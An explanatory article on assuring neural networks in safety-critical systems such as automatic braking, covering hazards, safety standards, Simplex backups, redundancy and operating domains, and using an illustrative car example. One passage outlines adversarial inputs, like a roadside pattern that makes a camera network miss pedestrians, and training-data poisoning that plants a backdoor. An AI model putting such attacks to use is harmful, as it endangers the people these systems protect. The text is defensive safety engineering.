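# Neural networks in safety-critical systems: security, reliability and how the risks are controlled

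## What a learned component is and how it can fail

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or do serious damage to property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines, railway signalling and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Engineers have become very good at building such systems. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, reports that the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

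Engineers now also put neural networks into these systems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and a part of a system that works this way is called a learned component. Learned components can do things that hand-written programs do badly, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, but they can also fail in ways that established safety engineering methods do not catch well.

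### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety standards draw much of their vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In a control system, a hazard is usually a state that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

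In this vocabulary, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context. Some risk always remains. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a label because readers take it as a promise that no risk remains, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The tolerable level also varies with time and use. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than airline passengers do today, and the same aircraft can have different levels of tolerable risk in commercial and military service.

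The example here is an invented car that brakes by itself for pedestrians, and every number given for it is illustrative. A camera feeds a neural network, and a radar feeds conventional software that calculates the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead. If either channel reports a pedestrian in the car's path, the car brakes. The two hazards are that the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or may brake hard for no reason and be hit by the car behind. The either-channel rule makes the first hazard less likely, because both channels have to miss the pedestrian, but it makes the second more likely, because a single false report is enough to trigger braking. The miss rate is the probability that the system fails to brake in an encounter that requires it. The risk to pedestrians depends on the miss rate, on how often people step in front of the car, and on whether the driver or the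 pedestrian can still react in time.

### How engineers traditionally show that a system is safe

In the traditional process, engineers first list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, decide on safeguards and write these down as safety requirements. They then design and build the system, test it, and monitor it in service. Many draw the process as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements through design to the finished parts, and the right arm runs up through tests, each of which checks a requirement on the same level. Verification means checking whether the team built the system correctly, and validation means checking whether the system suits its purpose.

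All of this works best when requirements are unambiguous. An overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) gives the example of a valve that should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to keep a pressure vessel from rupturing. A designer can build to that requirement, a reviewer can find the code that implements it, and a tester can raise the pressure and time the valve.

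Specification is a weak point even for conventional equipment. A British study cited by the IEC looked at 34 incidents with control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery. It traced 44% of the failures primarily to the specification and only 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and covers few industries, but it suggests that mistakes are more common in specifying a system than in designing and building it.

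### How a neural network works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. In the braking car the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels in a camera image, perhaps several million of them. They pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero:

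output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer gives a score for "pedestrian in the path". The car treats any score above a chosen threshold as a detection. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians but also causes more unnecessary braking, so choosing the threshold means accepting more of one hazard to reduce the other.

A training program sets the weights using labelled images. Engineers collect the images, and annotators draw a box around each pedestrian and label it. The program runs the images through the network, compares the outputs with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows with every missed object, wrong label and badly placed box. It then calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The National Academies note that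 training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee good performance on new ones.

For that reason, developers hold some data back. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes the usual division. Developers use training data to adjust the weights and validation data, often a sample from the same pool, to monitor training. They then assess the finished network on test data, which should be completely independent. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Some systems keep learning in use, but their developers would have to show that every possible later change is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

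### Why the traditional method does not carry over

Unlike the requirement for the valve, "recognise a pedestrian" cannot be spelled out exactly. Someone on crutches counts, and so does a child half hidden by a parked van, but a figure on a bus-stop poster does not. No one can write down which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian and which do not. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the correct output for every possible input, they could probably program the function without machine learning. In practice the training examples are the specification, and the National Academies add that it will always be incomplete, since no one can collect every combination of inputs. Where a label is wrong or a kind of pedestrian is missing, the examples differ from what the designers meant, and a reviewer has no complete document to check them against.

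The finished network is also hard to review. A reviewer can read a conventional program line by line and ask which requirement each line serves, but a large network has millions or billions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning that can be checked against a requirement. Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, do not handle "black box" software of this kind. He writes that statistical evaluation could in theory replace them, but that it is controversial for safety-related software.

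Neural networks are also harder to repair than conventional code. A programmer who corrects a faulty line can usually tell what else the change affects. Retraining a network can change its behaviour on any input, so fixing errors on pedestrians with umbrellas may cause new errors on cyclists, and the team has to repeat all the tests.

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a programming mistake and go away only when someone changes the system's design, manufacture or operation. The errors of a network with fixed weights are in principle systematic, because the same image gives the same wrong answer every time. But nobody can predict which images will cause errors, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the errors as if they were random.

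That leaves testing, and test results are usually summarised as an average. Suppose the car's developers test the camera network on 100,000 encounters with pedestrians and it misses 100, or one in 1,000. Only 1,000 of the encounters took place at night in rain, but they account for 50 of the misses. The network therefore misses one pedestrian in 20 in those conditions and about one in 2,000 everywhere else, a difference the overall average does not show. Training encourages this pattern because it aims to lower the average loss, and getting the common cases right lowers that average most. Even with the figure for rainy nights, a tester cannot tell whether the network will detect a particular person stepping off the kerb. The network may also be right about two similar images and wrong about a third that lies between them, since a small change in the input can change its output abruptly.

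According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, while the most critical conventional subsystems have to reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is loose, because a mislabelled photograph is not a dangerous machine failure. But the figures are more than seven orders of magnitude apart, and the committee considers it essentially impossible to close such a gap through statistical learning alone. It concludes that engineers have to design the rest of the system on the assumption that the network will sometimes be wrong. It does not conclude that networks should stay out of safety-critical systems, where they allow machines to work in places that no one has fully mapped or modelled, such as an ordinary street.

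The committee's most important finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures. Machine learning researchers tend to look for general-purpose methods and leave the conditions of use implicit in the data, while safety engineers want those conditions stated first. The committee sees minimal interaction between the fields, and writes that machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical domains without carefully examining all the risks. This is a panel's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the state of the standards. Many standards for safety-related systems do not directly consider machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it.

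### Ordinary error, distribution shift and attack

Some errors occur on the kind of input the developers planned for. A distant pedestrian in poor light may cover only a few ambiguous pixels. Annotators mislabel some examples, and the network learns those mistakes. It may also learn an accidental pattern. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A held-out test can easily fail to reveal this, because the test photographs tend to come from the same source and contain the same snow. Apart from accidental patterns, tests measure these ordinary errors better than other kinds of failure.

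Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those it was trained and tested on. It can raise the error rate without any change in the network. If the braking car goes on sale in a region where 20% of encounters happen at night in rain, instead of 1%, its camera network will miss about one pedestrian in 100, ten times the tested rate, even though its miss rate in each set of conditions is unchanged. The National Academies describe the same effect in medicine, when an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital is used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. For this kind of failure, the remedy begins with knowing the conditions of use, because an engineer who knows how common each condition is can recalculate the overall error rate.

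That calculation no longer works for deliberate attacks. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or designed to make the network give a wrong output. In an example that the National Academies reproduce, a change too slight for the human eye makes AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, label a school bus as an ostrich. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to many of them add up to a change large enough to move the image across the boundary that the network has learned between buses and ostriches. Researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. An attacker can find suitable changes by automatic search.

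Suppose a certain pattern on a roadside sign makes the car's camera network miss anyone standing beside it, and that the pattern turns up by chance in one encounter in a billion. It would be a negligible cause of accidents, accounting for about one in a million of the network's misses. A tester could run 100 million encounters and probably never meet it. But if someone discovers the pattern and pastes it up at a busy crossing, it is present in every encounter there. To estimate the risk of an accident, an engineer multiplies how often a condition arises by how often the system fails under it. An attacker controls how often the condition arises, so its natural rarity gives no protection. The risk of an attack depends on whether a failing input exists, how hard it is to find, and whether someone can get it in front of the camera and has a reason to.

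The car may still brake, because a printed pattern need not affect the radar. But an attacker who wants the car to brake without cause has to fool only one channel, and can pick the weaker one. An attacker can also act before the car is on the road by tampering with the training data, which is known as poisoning. This can change what the network learns, and can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

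### Malfunction, insufficiency and security

Safety concerns harm that the system causes, while security concerns harm that someone does to the system. A thief who copies the car's software breaches its security but injures nobody. The pattern at the crossing involves both, because the attacker interferes with the car, which then hits a pedestrian.

Functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508, is the part of overall safety that depends on units "operating correctly in response to their inputs", according to the entry *functional safety* (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's official vocabulary. The corresponding standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Examples of malfunctions are the car's radar losing power and a memory fault corrupting the network's weights.

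Now suppose the lens is clean and the processor computes every sum correctly, but the network gives a man in a dark coat a score just below the threshold. The car fails to brake even though it is operating as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the standard known as ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which arise from insufficient specification or performance in a system without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. ISO singles out machine learning as an area where these causes matter, and the standard also covers emergency intervention systems like the one in this car.

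In March 2018, for example, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By Ladkin's account, the sensors had detected her, but the system's classification of what they had detected kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car, and Uber's own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. On this account, the crash resulted from faults in interpretation and design rather than from a broken part.

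The line between the two standards is slightly blurred, because IEC count an incorrect specification among the causes of systematic failure. An engineer could therefore file a forgotten case, such as people who push bicycles, under either one. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a team could deal with every malfunction under ISO 26262 and every insufficiency under ISO 21448 and still have done nothing about the attacker's pattern at the crossing.

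## Deciding what the network may control and what backs it up

How much harm a neural network can do depends largely on what its designers let it control. A network that chooses the music in a car can make mistakes every day without injuring anyone, but frequent mistakes by a network that controls the brakes would injure people. Before training a braking network, the development team has to list the hazards, set a maximum acceptable rate for each, and decide how much to rely on the network to prevent them.

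### Finding the hazards

Engineers usually look for hazards by going through a design function by function and asking how each could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, they use guidewords as prompts. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a British guide for practitioners, includes "none", "too much", "too late" and "other than" in its list. For the braking car, "none" means that it fails to brake for a pedestrian. "Too late" means that it detects the pedestrian when it can no longer stop, which a test that only counts detections would record as a success. "Too much" means an emergency stop where gentle slowing would have been enough, and "other than" means braking for a figure on a poster. Engineers can also use a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures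 that could cause it, or a failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from each part and works forward to the effects of its failure.

For learned components, the Institution of Engineering and Technology adds prompts such as inaccurate prediction and distribution shift, and suggests including a data scientist in the analysis, who may know of failures the others haven't seen. It also notes that a network outside the safety system can still increase the number of times that system has to act, and each extra demand is another chance for it to fail. If a lane-keeping network drives too close to the kerb, for example, the emergency brake will have to act more often.

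The team first tries to remove the hazards on the list rather than guard against them. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives the order of preference in IEC 61508: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Limiting the car to 30 km/h near schools belongs to the first step, and it shortens the stopping distance whether or not the network works. Automatic braking belongs to the second step, and a warning in the owner's manual belongs to the third.

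### Setting a tolerable rate and dividing it up

The team then decides how often each remaining hazard may occur. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. It limits failures at each level in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function acts more than once a year or continuously | Probability of failure each time, if the function acts once a year or less |
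|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A SIL also determines which development methods the standard recommends, because engineers can rarely measure such low rates in software directly.

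Carmakers use a related scheme, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of ISO 26262, which runs from A to D. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how the team assigns a level to each hazard, which then applies to the hazard's safety goal and to all the requirements that follow from that goal. The team bases the level on judgements about severity, exposure and how well people can control the situation, rather than on a failure rate. The example here uses failure rates to show the arithmetic.

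Suppose the team decides that the car may dangerously fail to brake at most once per million hours of driving, and that an encounter requiring braking comes up once per thousand hours. Both figures are illustrative. A million hours then contain 1,000 such encounters, of which the car may miss one:

allowed miss rate = tolerable failures per hour ÷ encounters per hour = 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻³

The target is therefore a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, which lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the per-hour column. The calculation is cautious because it counts every miss as dangerous, although some drivers will brake in time and some pedestrians will jump back. The target depends heavily on where people drive. In a city centre with ten times as many encounters, the same tolerable failure rate would allow a miss rate of only 1 in 10,000.

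The 1 in 1,000 has to cover failures in every part of the system, from the camera lens to the brake pads. If the team reserves 1 in 10,000 for failures of the brakes, the power supply and the processors, 9 in 10,000 remain for failures to detect the pedestrian. The camera network missed 1 in 1,000 in the developers' tests, so it would slightly exceed this allowance on its own. In the region with more rainy nights it misses about 1 in 100, roughly eleven times the allowance. Either the network has to improve a great deal or something else has to help detect pedestrians.

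Needless braking needs its own limit, which can be looser because the driver behind often manages to stop.

### Classifying the network's role

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its part in the safety function and by how far existing methods can assure the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 distinguishes six usage levels, shown here with invented examples from cars.

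| Usage level | Part played by the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | The camera network triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but does not make its decisions | A network reports dirt on the lens |
| B1 | Works only during development, on a function that can then decide automatically | A network helps to derive braking rules that run as ordinary software |
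| B2 | Works only during development, on a function that does not decide automatically | A network helps to write the software for a warning light |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the car near crossings, so the emergency brake acts less often |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and, because of strict separation, cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer chooses music |

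The other axis has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk to the required level. No such methods are known for Class III. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that carry out a network's multiplications may be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

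At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards whatever the class, because the network is separated from the safety function. At every other level, Class II technology needs additional requirements, and for Class III ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set in January 2024. Networks at levels A1 to C must also finish training before they go into use. The camera network is at level A1, so the team can only justify it by showing that it belongs in Class II. TR 5469 gives no numerical test for this, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the testing, monitoring and proof available for a large vision network are good enough.

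The scheme therefore gives designers a strong reason to move the network down the table. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes one such design, in which an AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to plant operators. Its designers assign it to level D because an independent emergency shutdown, built on conventional logic, performs the safety function. If the prediction is wrong, the shutdown still works. But an operator who sees a reassuring forecast may wait longer before closing a valve, and the shutdown would then have to act more often. This kind of indirect effect defines level C, so the classification depends on both how people use the display and how the wiring separates the two systems.

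### Putting a limit on the output

Where the network must influence a safety function, engineers choose among a few basic arrangements. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of workshop slides on the draft of TR 5469, describes three: a conventional backup that takes over from the network, a supervisor that keeps the network's actions within a safe range, and redundant networks whose outputs go to a vote. Egawa and Mariani propose redundancy where designers can find neither a backup nor suitable limits.

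A supervisor that enforces limits is often called a safety cage. It is a small conventional program between the network and the machinery, and it blocks or trims any command outside fixed bounds. On an infusion pump, it could enforce a maximum dose per hour whatever the network recommends. The Institution of Engineering and Technology expects that many systems will need such a rule-based layer. The cage's great advantage is that engineers can specify, review and test it by ordinary methods without understanding the network.

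A cage works well when someone can write down what a safe output is. A maximum dose is easy to state, but the right output for the braking car depends on whether a pedestrian is there, which the designers could not write rules to determine. The team could still use a cage to reduce the danger of needless braking. Suppose the car normally brakes at 7 m/s² in an emergency, and the cage limits it to 3 m/s² when only the camera reports a pedestrian. From 50 km/h, the car then needs about 32 metres to stop instead of 14. A false alarm from the camera becomes much less dangerous to the car behind, but a correct alarm also does less to protect a pedestrian whom the radar has missed.

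The cage also does not catch omissions. If the network fails to detect an obstacle on the road, "do not brake" is still a permitted command, so the cage lets it through.

### A verified backup that takes over

The Simplex architecture gives a machine two controllers. One performs well but is too complex to verify, and the other is simple enough that engineers can prove how it behaves. The complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. In a car, for example, the monitor must switch while there is still enough distance to brake to a stop.

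The design began with control systems, where engineers can often calculate which states are recoverable. Perception is harder, since the backup has to find out for itself that the network has missed something. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that does this with lidar, a sensor that measures distances by laser. Its safety layer does not try to recognise pedestrians. It uses a geometric method to detect that some object is there, and the designers have derived when detection is certain. An object at distance x is certain to register if its height y satisfies

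y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, the safety layer is certain to detect a child one metre tall at up to 35 metres. If the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within that distance from any speed up to about 68 km/h. The result is a provable maximum safe speed, which no test of the network alone could supply.

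The safety layer causes a great deal of unnecessary braking. It has no information about lanes, so it may stop for an object beside the car's path, and its only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues try to reduce this by letting the two layers exchange information. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. It brakes unless the new plan passes a check. The safety layer also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle the network has not detected. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away.

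Traditional designs avoid letting the safety layer rely on a network's output. *Synergistic Simplex* justifies doing so with a proof that the safety guarantee still holds if the borrowed information comes from a function independent of obstacle detection, the function that the safety layer protects. A fault in obstacle detection alone then still cannot cause a collision. This condition rules out borrowing from anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because a single fault in that source could mislead both layers.

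Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator, in clear daylight and without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed the same commands with an obstacle present. Each design drove each scenario ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone crashed in every run, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. When the obstacle was near the lane but not in it, none of the designs crashed. The network alone finished the route in all ten runs, Perception Simplex in one, and the new design in seven. The new design's completed runs took about 15 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone.

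That is good evidence for the claim about fewer needless stops, although ten runs per design are not enough to tell how large the benefit would be on real roads. The main driving model could not accept constraints, so the team had to use a different simulator to test the other link, in which the safety layer asks for a new plan. There the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its lane, but no experiment combined both links.

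The safety guarantee assumes that the sensors work, that the lane estimate is correct and that obstacles do not move towards or across the car's path. The last assumption holds for a parked lorry but not for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, so the proof would not cover the main hazard of the braking car.

The paper's independence assumption requires only that neither function's output feeds into the other. The lane and obstacle estimates meet this definition, but both come from the same driving model and sensors, so glare could spoil both at once. Bansal and colleagues accept that the new design is less safe than Perception Simplex in that case. They call the difference marginal, but their formula allows it to be large. Nobody has measured the real inputs, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that both estimates are wrong, that the lane error alone would cause a dangerous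 failure with probability 0.2 and the obstacle error with probability 0.9, and that the lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The probability of a dangerous failure is then 0.20 under Perception Simplex, 0.56 under the new design and 0.92 with no safety layer.

### Two channels and their common causes

The braking car's either-channel rule is a form of redundancy. Take the rainy region again, and suppose that the radar, like the camera, misses 1 in 100 encounters there. If the misses are independent, the car misses a pedestrian only when two unrelated failures coincide:

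0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Together, two mediocre channels would then fail far less often than the 9 in 10,000 that the team has allowed for detection. This makes redundancy very attractive, but the benefit depends on the channels failing independently.

A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several channels at once. Mud can cover both sensors, a voltage drop can shut down both processors, and a low bridge may confuse the two in the same place. Suppose that 4% of each channel's misses come from causes that always affect both, and that the remaining 96% are independent. The joint miss rate is the shared part plus the chance of two separate misses:

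0.04 × 0.01 + (0.96 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0004 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0005

This is about 5 in 10,000, five times the figure for independent channels. The shared causes account for only 4% of each channel's misses but about four-fifths of the joint misses. The pair still meets its allowance of 9 in 10,000, but it would exceed that if the shared fraction rose above about 8%. Improving both channels would then help little unless the improvements also removed the shared causes.

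The 4% is an assumption, and for learned components it is hard to replace with a measurement. To see 50 joint misses at this rate, testers would need about 100,000 encounters in realistic conditions. Dependence can also arise without any single event that knocks out both channels. Imagine a second sensor that, like the camera, misses 1 in 20 at night in rain and 1 in 2,000 otherwise, and whose misses are independent of the camera's within each set of conditions. With 20% of encounters on rainy nights, the joint rate is

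0.2 × 0.05² + 0.8 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.0005

again about 5 in 10,000. The two channels simply find the same encounters difficult. A radar does not need light, and if its misses were spread evenly over all conditions, the joint rate would fall back to about 1 in 10,000. A second camera would probably share more of the first one's difficulties, even with a different network behind it.

Designers therefore try to make channels differ as much as possible. Egawa and Mariani suggest using separate development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, as well as different formulations of the problem. Two networks with different training data can still share a blind spot, for example if neither dataset includes images of people on crutches. Their slides contain no failure data, so we can't tell from them how much dependence each measure removes.

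The voting rule also affects how often the car stops needlessly. If each channel causes one needless emergency stop per 10,000 hours, the either-channel rule produces about two. Requiring both channels to agree would nearly eliminate needless stops, but the car would miss any pedestrian that either channel missed, about 2 in 100. With three independent channels of this quality and a rule that any two must agree, the miss rate would be about 3 in 10,000 and needless stops would also be rare. This design needs a third sensor and processor, however, and the calculation leaves out failures that the third channel could share with the others.

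An attacker can also create a common cause on purpose, for instance by altering the software that combines the two channels.

### Handing over to a person

Many designs use a human as the fallback. In a car, for example, the system sounds an alarm and the driver is supposed to take over. This is inexpensive, and a person can deal with situations nobody planned for. But people need time to take over, and they watch a machine less closely when it usually works.

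*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of takeover time and performance, cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues of 129 studies on takeover time. The meta-analysis found an average of roughly three seconds, and longer times among drivers holding a device or looking at a screen. Many of the experiments took place in simulators, where participants know someone is observing them, so drivers on a long and uneventful journey may well be slower. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, though they matter most to safety, and a driver who has put a hand on the wheel may not yet have understood the situation.

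If a driver takes three seconds to respond to an alarm, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres before it begins to slow down. It would reach a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead in less than two seconds, so a driver who has to wait for an alarm cannot serve as the backup in that situation. Handover is more plausible when the system can give long notice, for instance when rain begins or a lens gradually gets dirty, provided the car can slow down or stop if nobody responds. Even then, something has to detect that the network is in difficulty, and there may be no alarm when the network reports an empty road with high confidence.

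The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a human backup. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the operator had failed to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The job was also part of the problem, because it required her to sit and wait for a rare event, which people do badly. A driver is also not fully independent of the camera, since someone looking through a wet windscreen at night has trouble with the same encounters as the network does.

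Operators in industrial plants often have more time than drivers but face similar problems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further errors. It still recommends keeping people involved in important decisions, partly because this keeps them in practice. That works only if operators regularly do some of the work themselves, since merely approving recommendations gives them little practice.

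### Should networks stay out of the highest-integrity functions?

CISA issued the guidance on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the systems that run a dam or a water treatment works. The guidance is voluntary. Its clearest restriction is on large language models, which are networks that generate text in response to a prompt. CISA and its partners say these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments.

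Their two reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can produce plausible but false information that an operator might act on. Developers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can lead to different answers. An engineer testing a shutdown rule needs to know that it will respond the same way to the same input next time.

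The guidance allows some networks in industrial control. According to CISA and its partners, some modern controllers already run small trained models to detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state. For such uses, they recommend keeping a person in the loop where AI controls equipment, setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and writing procedures for bypassing the AI. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access, so that an attacker who takes over the AI gains no route to the controllers. This is expert advice, not the result of a comparative study, but most of it follows directly from how networks fail.

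Older safety standards are stricter. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for SIL 2 or above, since AI may compromise properties such as predictable behaviour, freedom from design faults and verifiability. The paper finds similar restrictions in standards for nuclear plants and avionics. However, the IEC 61508 entry covers only AI used for correcting faults, which is narrower than the paper suggests, and "not recommended" means that a developer has to justify the choice. The listed concerns still apply at least as strongly to a large vision network as to AI used for correcting faults.

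The figures for the braking car support caution. To keep dangerous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, the miss rate would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. Even if none of their misses had a common cause, the camera and radar would barely approach that rate, and they could not reach the rate of below 1 in 100,000 required for SIL 4. Where a pressure switch or a light curtain can do the job, there is little reason to accept the extra uncertainty of a network, and CISA and its partners advise plant owners to consider established technology first.

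The argument for excluding neural networks is weaker where no conventional alternative exists. Excluding them from pedestrian detection would leave the task to the radar and the driver, and both miss people a camera network would detect. The Institution of Engineering and Technology makes a similar point about threats that no earlier system could detect and decisions that people often get wrong. It considers AI easier to justify where a wrong decision has minor consequences or where other protection can guarantee safety.

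The team can reasonably let the camera network trigger the brakes, because a camera and a radar together miss fewer pedestrians than the radar alone. It should not let the network override the radar or disable the driver's brake pedal. Then, if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, that person is no worse off than they would be with a car without the network, as long as the driver has not started to rely on it. The network also adds a new danger, needless braking, which the team has to limit separately.

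## Setting the operating conditions and collecting data that match them

The braking car may miss at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, but the team still has to decide where and when that target applies, because the same network can do well on dry suburban streets and badly in fog. The team therefore writes down the conditions in which the car has to work, collects data from them, and checks how well the data match.

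### Writing down the operating domain

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system has to work, including places, weather, light, speeds and users. Engineers often call it the operational design domain. A NASA report on neural networks in aircraft, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), describes this domain using parameters, which are variables of the system's input.

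For the braking car, the team might choose, for example, paved roads in towns, speeds up to 60 km/h, rain up to 10 mm per hour, visibility of at least 100 metres and any time of day, but no snow. Limits should be measurable, because a developer and an assessor can easily disagree about what "moderate rain" means. The list also has to include the people the car may meet, such as children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles.

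The network needs its own operating domain because it receives images of the street through a particular lens. When it rains, those images also contain drops on the glass and reflections from wet asphalt. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses separate terms for the domain of the whole system and that of its learned component. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA also expects the component's domain to guide how developers select, collect and prepare their data. The paper's 2025 preprint adds that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes its own method.

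A network can be unreliable both inside and outside its domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a network that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, so the makers have to keep the car out of China or make sure it can recognise unfamiliar signs. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few images of it, in which case the makers can collect more. The network may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. More images may not help then, and the developers may have to change the training method or the network.

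### From conditions to data requirements

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show how to turn an operating domain into data requirements. They apply their method, AMLAS, to a network that finds road signs. Six features describe its operating conditions: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly it is damaged. Rain, for example, can be "none", "low", "med" or "high". Across all these conditions, the network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the network misses signs, detects signs that aren't there, or places boxes badly.

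The next step in AMLAS is to check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant data resemble what the system will meet in use. In the example, the images have to resemble those from the vehicle's camera and show only signs found on UK roads. The available images came from Germany and from a different camera. Paterson and colleagues accept the camera because it has the same resolution and comparable performance, and they call for removing any signs that do not apply in the UK. For the braking car, the camera comparison would have to include low sun, since two cameras with the same resolution can respond very differently to glare.

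A dataset is complete if it contains every feature of concern, and the example requires samples of each viable combination of features. Analysis showed that too few images contained heavy rain, so synthetic samples were added. Paterson and colleagues do not report whether these samples improve detection in real heavy rain.

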